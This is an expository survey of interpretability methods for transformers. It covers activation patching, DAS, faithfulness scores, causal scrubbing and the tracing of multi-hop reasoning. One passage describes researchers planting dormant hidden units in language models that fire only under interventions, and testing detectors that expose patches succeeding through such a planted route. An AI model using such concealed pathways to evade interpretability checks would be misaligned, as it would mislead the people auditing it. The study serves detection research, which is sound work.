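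Some harmful effects of patching appear only in certain contexts, so tests that don't vary the context can miss them. When Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third class to this network, it still assigns the first patched input to class A while the signal is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1, it assigns that input to the third class, although it assigns no natural input to that class at those values.

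Their remedy is an extra training term for DAS, the counterfactual latent loss. It compares the patched vector ĥ with h_CL, the average of natural vectors that have the properties the patch is supposed to produce:

loss = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, giving this term a small weight reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange accuracy. In a synthetic task, training on a version of this term alone reduced a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions found this way transferred better to new classes. But the term penalises harmless as well as harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

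### Detecting the right answer for the wrong reason

Nobody knows in advance which successful patches in a real model worked through its usual mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the normalised input to a later MLP, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The unit outputs zero on all these prompts, so the model's answers don't change. It becomes active only if an intervention pushes x further along u than any prompt does. To label a successful intervention, Liu and Chen repeat it with the planted units switched off. If the answer flips back, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

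The experiments comprised 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. In one task, the model chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet", and in the other it chooses "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Some planted pathways push individual neurons outside their natural range. Others spread their effect over 128 neurons and keep each one within its range, so only the combination is unusual.

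The simplest detector measures the distance from the patched activation to the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen's own detector looks downstream instead. It reruns the intervention while forcing every later MLP neuron at the final position to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears:

score = max(0, lead − lead with neurons held in range) / typical natural lead

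The score is 1 if a patch produces a lead of 2, the lead falls to −1 when the neurons are held in range, and the typical natural lead is 3. A variant first moves the neurons' joint activity towards nearby natural patterns.

The table shows how well each detector separated wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. The measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover all models and both tasks.

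| Detector | Some neurons out of range | All neurons in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Holding neurons in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Natural patterns first, then range | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural activations was often worse than guessing at identifying genuine successes, because successes that used the wrong mechanism tended to lie closer to natural activations. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Checking that a patched activation looks natural is therefore a poor way to rule out a wrong-mechanism success.

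The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because the detector tests for the same kind of abnormality the researchers planted. The in-range pathways are a harder test, and no detector reliably beat guessing on them for the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

### How a dormant pathway can imitate the right one

A patch can also give the expected output through a component that the model doesn't normally use for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values and then into one output:

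h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The value h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The value h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h₃ carries information from the input to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. Patching h₂ alone replaces zero with zero. But now suppose the researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the two. The general formula is

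h_patched = h + ((h_source − h) · v) v

The source is (5, 0, 5) and the target is (1, 0, 1), so their difference along v is 4/√2. Adding that multiple of v to the target raises each of the first two values by 2, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the researcher had patched the direction that carries the input. But here the difference in h₁ determined the size of the patch, and the patch changed the output through h₂.

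This can happen in transformer MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first. They searched in the ninth layer's MLP, which plays little part in Wang and colleagues' circuit, and in the residual stream just after it. They measured the percentage of the correct name's lead that each patch removed, so a value above 100 percent means the wrong name is ahead on average.

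| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that the name movers' queries can't read. The residual direction works with or without this part. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They consider residual-stream patches safer because everything earlier layers contribute at a position must pass through the stream.

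### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that such directions will be common in MLPs but object to calling them illusions. They regard these directions as ordinary facts about how networks represent information.

They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test because it can reject a genuine direction. In the small network, the direction (0, 0, 1) selects h₃, which carries the signal. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shortened vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, not to 5. But the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the connected part to that length gives the full 5. The connected part of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 when rescaled, because a network with only one output has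 only one connected direction. With or without rescaling, the test can't tell good directions from bad ones in this toy network. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden values would swap the roles of the directions.

Wu and colleagues consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 percent of cases, while DAS directions in their own work on another model reached about 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a single one that removes nearly half the lead matters even if the answer rarely flips. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. That experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training could have produced a direction that simply inserts the second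 answer.

The two groups disagree less about the MLP than their titles suggest. Both believe it holds hardly any information about name position, which Wu and colleagues conclude from the 4 percent. A patch that removes 46.7 percent of the lead is evidence that the direction can influence the answer, but the −8 percent for the whole MLP is good evidence that the model doesn't normally use the MLP in this way.

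### How often trained patches take the wrong route

Liu and Chen's experiments show that DAS readily finds hidden pathways when they exist. In the pronoun task, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successes depended mainly on planted pathways when those pathways could push single neurons out of range. For "is" and "are", where the natural signal is stronger, the share was at most 7 percent in GPT-2 but reached 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. A direction can therefore achieve high interchange accuracy while bypassing the model's own mechanism.

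In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity cut the share of successes in the pronoun task that used the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty did not help when Liu and Chen barred searches from the genuine directions. Those searches still succeeded on some prompts, and at least 92 percent of these successes used the planted pathways.

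In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successful standard interventions depended heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The main exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B that could not use the main directions of variation. About 30 percent of its successes on "is" and "are" depended heavily on such neurons. These results suggest that ordinary patches rarely work by forcing single neurons to extreme values on these tasks. But the same check caught at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which neurons stayed within their natural range, so patches that work through unusual combinations of normal values could be much more common.

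### Many circuits in one small network

Even a realistic patch along a genuine pathway may support more than one account of the computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

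They first deleted every possible combination of neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. The circuits had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when patched. Many algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, while another checks whether each input is the only true one. The researchers tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

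When the layer width grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but choosing the sparsest circuit did not narrow them to one.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from noise, which means many wrong explanations can pass the tests. A prompt set with varied names and sentence structures is harder to fit by accident. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but they have not tested transformers. They also question whether an explanation must be unique. Several may be acceptable if the aim is to predict or control a model, but a researcher who claims that the model computes an answer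 in one particular way must rule out the others.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS usually looks for linear directions, but a model could represent an intermediate result in a more complicated way. To allow for this, a researcher can use a more flexible alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations so that certain coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher patches those coordinates and then converts the result back to the layer's original coordinates.

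Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can fit any network that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed (they are countable);
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- some activation in every layer can produce each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps;
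- the network solves the task.

The assumption that different prompts produce different activations in a layer explains much of the result. Given that assumption, a flexible enough map can identify the prompt from its activations and compute any variable from it, in which case the map is doing the computation that the researcher attributes to the model.

Their experiments show that this can happen in practice, even in models that can't do the task. They tested whether Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters implement an algorithm that chooses between two names by checking their order. With a non-linear map, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models perfectly at every size. With linear maps, the fit came close to perfect only after the 410-million-parameter model had learned the task.

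Linear maps therefore offer some protection, but only if we assume the model stores its variables linearly. They also don't rule out dormant pathways, since the direction in Makelov and colleagues' example is linear. Patching a head's entire output avoids the problem of flexible maps because there is no map to train.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

A stricter approach tests an entire explanation at once. Faithfulness is the share of the model's behaviour that remains when a researcher disables everything outside a proposed circuit:

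faithfulness = circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference

The 87 percent that Wang and colleagues reported for their 26 heads is a score of this kind. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed it with other reasonable settings. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of with averages, and when they disabled heads at every position instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them. It rose when they disabled individual connections between components, and the median was well over 100 percent when they did so at the circuit's specified positions. They find this worrying because this combination of settings best matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

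The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the full model's. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2/2.5, or 80 percent. Averaging the two percentages gives (50 + 200)/2, or 125 percent. Neither average shows that the circuit fails to match the model on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores varied widely across prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

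Other circuits also have scores far from 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another.

Some of these differences arise because the methods test different things. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a Tracr model runs a known program that calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of the model's connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection appears unnecessary. Setting the value to zero, however, removes the position information and breaks the program. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out positions counts as part of the task. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation method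 produced it.

A highly faithful circuit can also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests separately whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal. In two of the six published circuits it examined, removing 20 percent of the connections made little difference.

### Causal scrubbing

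Faithfulness tests whether a set of components is sufficient, but not what each component does. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, tests claims about the information each component carries. If a hypothesis implies that two activations are equivalent, swapping them should not affect the model's behaviour.

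The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of intermediate results and matches each result to a part of the model. The test then works backwards from the output. For each matched part, it picks another prompt on which the hypothesis gives the same intermediate result and uses that prompt to supply the activation. It repeats this for the inputs to that part. Any part that the hypothesis calls irrelevant gets its activation from a random prompt. The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

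loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right next token. L_model is the loss of the normal model, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps. L_random is the loss after shuffling the right answers among the prompts, so that they have no relation to the model's outputs. If the three losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 2.2, the score is (2.2 − 0.6)/(2.2 − 0.2), or 80 percent. The score is above 100 percent if L_scrubbed is lower than L_model, and below zero if L_scrubbed is higher than L_random.

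Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of the S-inhibition heads between prompts with different names in the same positions, which is much like a single scrubbing step. The swap would have changed nothing if these heads carried only the position of the repeated name, but it lowered the logit difference.

Passing the test is evidence that the distinctions the hypothesis ignores have little effect on the loss, on average, for the prompts tested. It does not confirm the details the hypothesis includes. Suppose someone adds the false claim that the S-inhibition heads also carry the location, "the store". The test would then swap their outputs only between prompts with the same location, so the swaps would be less disruptive and the hypothesis would pass more easily. In the extreme case, a hypothesis that every activation depends on the entire prompt allows no swaps between different prompts,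 so it recovers 100 percent of the loss but explains nothing. Two rival algorithms also get the same score if they treat the same activations as equivalent.

A failure is more informative, but it can have a cause other than a mistake in the hypothesis. Each swapped activation is natural by itself, but activations from several prompts may form a combination that the model never produces. As with single patches, this unnatural state could cause the damage. Interactions between components make this harder to rule out when many activations are swapped at once.

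The full test also takes a lot of computation because it treats every path from input to output separately. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through any of 12 heads or skip attention, then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, paths through the model. Miller and colleagues left path-level tests out of their comparison for this reason. Most detailed applications have been to small models. Examples include Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* studies of induction and of a model that checks whether brackets match, and later work on a transformer that finds paths through trees.

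## Several reasoning steps inside one forward pass

Completing the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. The prompt doesn't mention Lennon, so a model that takes the question one step at a time must represent him somewhere in its activations before it can retrieve his wife. A bridge state is an intermediate result that must be available before the final answer. In questions like this one, researchers call each fact a hop and the person who links the facts the bridge entity.

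A model could also reach "Yoko Ono" without ever representing Lennon, so the right answer doesn't show that the intermediate step took place. A researcher who claims it did has to establish three things.

| Condition | Suitable tool | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations represent the bridge | Probe, logit lens or Patchscopes | "Lennon" is readable at some layer and position |
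| The model uses it | Patching in the state for another singer | The answer becomes that singer's spouse |
| The model computed it from the previous step | Changing or blocking the earlier step, then reading the bridge again | Another song title leads to another singer |

Finding an intermediate result in a model's activations is weak evidence that the model uses it to reach its answer. A model that has just read "the performer of Imagine" may well represent Lennon whatever the prompt asks about him, and the letter-counting models represented the right count even when they gave the wrong one.

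Swapping the state is a better test of whether the model uses it than adding noise, because a swap should produce a specific new answer. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports an example from a model that takes images and text. The model saw a Canadian flag and had to name the administrative division that contains the country's capital. When the researchers changed only components related to the country, the answer went from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Across 40 such questions, changing the country could redirect the final answer, but changing the capital as well gave better control. Either the country-only edit was incomplete or the model had some information about the capital that did not pass through its representation of the country.

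The third condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a model retrieves Lennon from the song title alone, without using the word "performer". Lennon would be readable from the activations and would determine the answer, but the model would not have carried out the first hop. Replacing "performer" with another relation would reveal this, because the bridge state would not change.

### Right answers without a bridge state

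The simplest shortcut is an association between the song and the answer. Texts about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so a model might complete even "The spouse of Imagine is" with her name. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such cases from a set of 82,020 two-hop questions in *Hopping Too Late*, the source of the Lennon example. They tested each question once without the song and once without the first relation, and dropped the question if the model still gave the right answer. This removed 10 to 14 percent of the questions, depending on the model.

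Filtering out questions that a model can answer from a shortened prompt can't rule out a model that has memorised the whole combination. Such a model works like a lookup table with an entry that maps "Imagine, performer, spouse" to "Yoko Ono". It needs every word of the prompt, so it fails on both shortened versions and the question stays in the dataset. Changing any word changes its answer, as it would in a model that reasons in steps, but the lookup model has no intermediate state for Lennon that a researcher could read or swap.

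Language models seem to do two-hop recall both by computing the intermediate result and by going directly to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, decoded the residual stream during two-hop recall and found the intermediate result in some cases but no trace of it in others. The direct method dominated where adding roughly the same vector to each starting word's embedding leads to the right answer's embedding. In those cases, a model could skip the middle step with a single addition. A missing trace doesn't prove that the model took this shortcut, since the intermediate result can be present in a form that the decoder misses. But the link with the embeddings makes a shortcut the more natural explanation.

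### A model that climbs a tree

The most complete account of steps inside one forward pass comes from *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), in which Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a small transformer to find paths through binary trees with 16 numbered nodes. The model has six layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of width 128 and 1.2 million parameters. Its prompt lists the tree's 15 edges, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node with no children), and then the root. The model must write out the path from the root to the goal.

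After training on 150,000 trees, the transformer produced the correct complete path for 99.7 percent of 15,000 new trees. By the researchers' formula, there are about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, too many for it to memorise.

In a smaller tree with the edges 7→2, 2→5, 7→9, 9→3 and 3→8, the root is 7 and the goal is 8. The model has to choose between 2 and 9 as the next node, but neither edge out of 7 indicates which branch contains the goal. Working upwards from the goal is easier because no node has more than one parent. The trained model does this at the last position, one edge per layer.

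| Layer | Edge the head reads | Node it copies | Path held at the last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 8, the goal | 8 |
| 2 | 3→8 | 3 | 3→8 |
| 3 | 9→3 | 9 | 9→3→8 |
| 4 | 7→9 | 7 | 7→9→3→8 |

The path now connects the goal to the current node. The node just below 7 on this path is 9, which is the right answer. The model adds 9 to the sequence and runs again.

For this to work, each edge must be available at a single position. The prompt gives an edge as two tokens, a source and a target, and the first layer's head copies the source into the target's position. Linear probes, trained and tested on 8,000 examples each, confirmed this. At the target's position, they identified the full edge with an F1 score of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the source's position, the score rose only from 0.13 to 0.19, because that position can't attend to the target that follows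 it. The score for reading the goal from the path's positions rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

From the second layer on, the heads act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. If the last position holds node B, a deduction head attends to the position whose target is B and copies the source, A. It works like an induction head in reverse, copying the token before the match instead of the one after it.

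The researchers tested this account with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer ℓ only writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. In our example, the third layer's output could come from any tree in which 9 is two edges above the goal. These swaps preserved close to 100 percent of the model's performance on paths of up to five edges. Under this account, five edges is the maximum because the first of the six layers only prepares the edges.

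Scrubbing is good evidence for the second condition. The later layers continued correctly from a node that came from another tree, so the other information in the swapped output evidently did not matter. The evidence that each node was computed from the one before it is less direct. The researchers could verify the deduction mechanism from the weights only in layer 2, because the MLPs made the same calculation intractable for later layers. For those layers they relied on the attention patterns and the scrubbing result. A more direct test would insert a node from the wrong branch, such as node 5, after layer 2 and check that layer 3 then fetches its parent, node 2.

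### Paths longer than the model is deep

In a 16-node tree, the goal can be more than five edges away, and the model often still finds the next step, partly by working at several positions at once. It uses some of the commas in the prompt, and some of the source tokens whose information has been copied elsewhere after the first layer, as working memory. The researchers call these positions register tokens.

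Each register token starts at a node and climbs the tree from there, as the last position does. Suppose the last position has climbed from G to B and holds B→C→G, while a register token has climbed from B to A and holds A→E→B. The last position can then copy the register token's path and move up two more edges in one step.

The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so their starting nodes can't depend on where the goal is. The starting node depends mostly on the token's position. The token at position 36, for instance, usually starts from node 6, but it starts from another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet.

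A probe recovered the expected paths from the register tokens after layer 4 with an F1 score of 0.93. To check whether the model uses these paths, the researchers replaced the register tokens' activations at that point with those from another tree and measured the change in the logit difference. They tested only positions where the current node has more than one child. The replacement had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that. This result is convincing because the mechanism predicts no effect on short paths and an effect on long ones. Averaging over all path lengths would have made the register tokens look mildly useful everywhere.

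Even with the wrong paths in the register tokens, the model kept part of its preference for the right node. One reason is that the last two layers have a fallback that doesn't depend on the goal. The two heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node. Each of these edges raises the logit of its source and lowers the logit of its target. The fallback also lowers the logits of nodes already on the path.

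Suppose each edge adds or subtracts 1 and the small tree lacks the edge 2→5, so that 2 is a leaf. From node 7, the heads read 9→3 and 3→8. Node 9 gets +1, node 3 gets −1 and +1, node 8 gets −1, and node 2 gets nothing. The model would choose 9, which is correct because 2 is a leaf and isn't the goal. If the edge 2→5 is present, node 2 also gets +1 and ties with node 9, so the heuristic doesn't determine the next step. The heuristic works well on long paths because they leave few of the tree's 16 nodes for side branches.

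Probes for the children of the current node scored 0 after layer 4, 0.48 after layer 5 and 0.98 after layer 6, which fits a mechanism in the last two layers. When the researchers exempted the relevant contributions of these layers from scrubbing, they recovered most of the performance on paths of every length. This result is weaker evidence than the first, since the test is easier to pass when the hypothesis permits fewer swaps.

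The five-edge limit arises because the model does all the work before it outputs its first token. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single layer is enough for the same task if the model first writes out the path from the goal back to the root.

### Why this model was so readable

The tree model was much easier to analyze than GPT-2 would be. It had one head per layer, so there was only one candidate for each move between positions, and no backup head in the same layer could take over. The attention was also nearly hard, with almost all of a head's weight on one position. This let the researchers read the source of each copy from the attention pattern, which is also how they derived the correct labels for the register-token probe. If each head had instead split its weight 0.4, 0.3 and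 0.3 across three positions, the same table would have left three candidates at every layer and 3⁵ = 243 possible chains over five layers.

The task also made the analysis easier, because each node had separate tokens for its roles as source and target, so the researchers never had to work out which role an activation referred to. They trained the model on shuffled edge lists but analyzed only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. They saw similar mechanisms with other orders, but with different register tokens. As *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out, two nodes in a tree have at most one path between them, so the task needs hardly any search.

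A similar architecture can learn a different method when the task changes. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) also used six layers with one head each, but with a residual stream of width 16 and no causal mask. The model had to find the next step towards a goal in graphs where several paths can lead to the same node. Each node's position stored a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets, rather than climbing step by step from the goal. If a position's set covers two steps and it reads from a position whose set covers the next two, its set then covers four. The number of steps covered can double at every layer, so three merges can cover eight steps. The number of layers therefore no longer matches the number of steps, and a researcher can't watch the path grow at any single position.

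The attention patterns in that model were misleading as well. In some layers, a position attended strongly to every token except the one that supplied the information, so following the largest weights would have led to the wrong connection. The researchers avoided this error by setting each attention weight to zero, then to a large value, and checking each time whether the output changed. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), a model that predicts shortest paths learned another method, which uses distances between embeddings instead of taking one step per layer.

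### Two-hop questions in pretrained models

Pretrained language models have many attention heads per layer, and nobody designed their training data around known intermediate results. Biran and colleagues made an early attempt to trace two-hop reasoning in such models. They studied six LLaMA and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. These are far larger than the models this kind of analysis usually starts with, but all are now several generations old.

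The researchers used Patchscopes to look for the bridge entity at the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") and for the answer at the end of the prompt. When the model answered correctly, they found the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46 to 75 percent of cases and the answer at the end in 71 to 86 percent. The bridge entity usually became readable in an earlier layer than the answer. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the averages were layer 7.7 for the bridge entity and layer 16.9 for the answer. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to "Imagine" in the middle layers often changed the answer. They concluded that early layers resolve the first hop, middle layers pass the result to the last position, and later layers resolve the second hop.

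This order suggested why models sometimes fail on questions that combine two facts they can recall separately. If a model identifies Lennon too late, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. To test this, Biran and colleagues took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue. This back-patching lets the model use its early layers again. It produced the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions the models had got wrong.

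Those figures are an upper limit because the researchers counted a question as fixed if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations in which the target layer comes before the source layer. They present the method as a form of analysis and say it isn't practical for answering questions, since nobody knows in advance which layers to choose.

The claim that failures come from a late first hop also has mixed support. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared three layers later on average when the model failed than when it succeeded (layer 11.9 against 8.9). In LLaMA 2 7B the gap was only 0.2 layers, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures. The evidence for a usual order of events is fairly good, but the timing of the first hop doesn't explain the failures in all six models.

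### Watching a bridge state form during training

A later study, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested the same explanation with known facts by training a model from scratch. The researchers invented 2,000 entities and 200 relations, and gave each entity 20 random facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". They trained an eight-layer GPT-2-style model on all 40,000 facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions used only 95 percent of the facts, so the model saw the other 5 percent only as individual facts.

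The table shows accuracy on new two-hop questions, split by whether the model had seen each fact in other two-hop questions or only on its own. The last column is for a modified model.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In two-hop questions | In two-hop questions | 100% | 100% |
| Only alone | In two-hop questions | over 80% | 97% |
| In two-hop questions | Only alone | near 0% | 97% |
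| Only alone | Only alone | near 0% | 84% |

The model knew all the individual facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the zeros. Early in training, it could answer the two-hop questions it had practised, but the logit lens showed the final answer becoming likely before the bridge entity had clearly formed. This suggests that the model had memorised the answers. Later in training, the bridge entity became readable at the first relation's position by layer 5, and the answer became more likely at the second relation's position from layer 6.

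To test whether the model used this state, the researchers replaced it with the layer-5 state from a different fact that leads to the same entity. For example, "Imagine, performer" and "Julian, father" both lead to Lennon, so either state should work for the second hop. They also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question with a different answer, so that the model couldn't reuse an answer already stored there. As a control, they added noise to the bridge state, which reduced accuracy.

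Early in training, these swaps mostly failed. Swaps with facts the model had practised in two-hop questions began to succeed at about the time it started answering new questions made from such facts. Swaps with facts it had seen only alone began to succeed later, together with the second row of the table. This timing supports the idea that the model generalises once it represents an entity the same way wherever the entity comes from. The early failures don't rule out bridge states at that stage, because the model could have represented the same entity differently after each fact, and a swap would then fail even if the model was using the state.

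Attention knockout showed when the second hop takes place. The researchers blocked the second relation's position from reading the first relation's position in three neighbouring layers at a time. This made almost no difference in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. With single facts, blocking the relation from reading its entity did serious damage only in the lower layers, because the model had already retrieved the answer by layer 5.

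The two results together explain the zeros in the table. The model learns a single fact in its lower layers, and the upper layers only convert the result into an output. When the same fact is the second hop of a question, the model needs it in layers 6 to 8, which never learned it. Biran and colleagues give the same explanation, but here the researchers controlled what each part of the model could have learned.

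A change to the architecture also tested the explanation. In the looped model, the top four layers have the same weights as the bottom four, so any fact in the lower layers is also available higher up. Accuracy on the two failing groups rose to 97 and 84 percent, though it was lower on real facts from Wikidata (79 and 66 percent). The bridge state also took on the format of an ordinary input, with a cosine similarity of 0.81 to the entity's own state after the first layer, compared with about zero in the standard model. These results are stronger evidence than the lens readings because the explanation predicted the effect of the change.

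### Family relations over two to ten hops

A two-hop problem has only one bridge state. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) studied problems with up to ten hops. Their prompts are short family stories. In one, Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is her son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. The model has to complete a sentence saying how Juan is related to Kenneth, and the answer is "grandson".

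The bridge states here are the relations to Kenneth so far: son for Gregory, then grandson for Jim, Adrian and Juan. The intermediate result stays the same after the third sentence, so seeing "grandson" through a lens doesn't show whether the model has finished or still has two sentences to process. Curth and colleagues measured how much of its depth the model uses as stories get longer, but didn't look for individual bridge states.

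Researchers applied the logit lens to 100 stories for each number of hops, in models from 117 million to 14 billion parameters. Words for family relations became readable about two-thirds of the way through every model. In most small models, accuracy on easy and hard stories began to rise at the same layer and stayed low. In some of the largest, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. This would be consistent with these models needing more layers for more reasoning steps.

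The correct answer could sometimes be read from the middle layers but was missing from the output. Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50 percent accuracy on ten-hop stories partway through its layers but only 10 percent at the end, so its final accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of what it had computed. Its top output token was often a blank line to fill in, which the researchers suspect happened because the prompt lacked the model's chat format.

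The patching experiment changed one relation word in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", then copied the hidden state from the original story back in at one position and layer. If this recovers the original prediction, the patched position holds the relation information at that layer, whether that is the changed word, where the information started, or the last position, where it has to arrive. The experiment used up to 30 stories per setting, all with only brothers and sisters before the change, and kept those where the change altered the model's prediction.

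In longer stories, the information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. It also tended to reach the last position earlier, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple chain of steps. The earlier arrival disappeared in stories with more varied relations, so it may depend on the siblings. The researchers set all negative scores to zero, which hides any position where restoring the original state pushed the model further from its original answer.

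They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either adjusting all the weights or only adding small trainable corrections to the attention weights (a method called LoRA). Both versions learned to solve new stories of the lengths they were trained on. In the fully fine-tuned models, accuracy on harder stories rose later in the network, and information about each relation took more layers to reach the end. These models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA versions kept their accuracy. This may be because the fully fine-tuned models already used all their layers for the training lengths and had none left for longer stories.

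The fine-tuned models also combined relations before they reached the question. Patching at later family words, and at some words in between, recovered part of the original answer. Restoring "brother" in a story that now had "uncle" had much less effect than restoring "uncle" in a story that now had "brother". The models had learned to give little attention to siblings, because a sibling usually leaves the final relation unchanged, and more to parents and uncles. When the researchers restored "brother" at one position, later positions still held the information they had already read from "uncle".

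### Where tracing breaks down as steps multiply

Each additional reasoning step requires more patching runs. Patching every relation in a story at every position and layer takes k × T × L runs for k relations, T tokens and L layers. A ten-hop story of 80 tokens would need 9,600 runs in GPT-2 small. That is feasible for a few dozen stories, but each run patches only one position, and the uncle example shows that a single position may no longer hold all the information.

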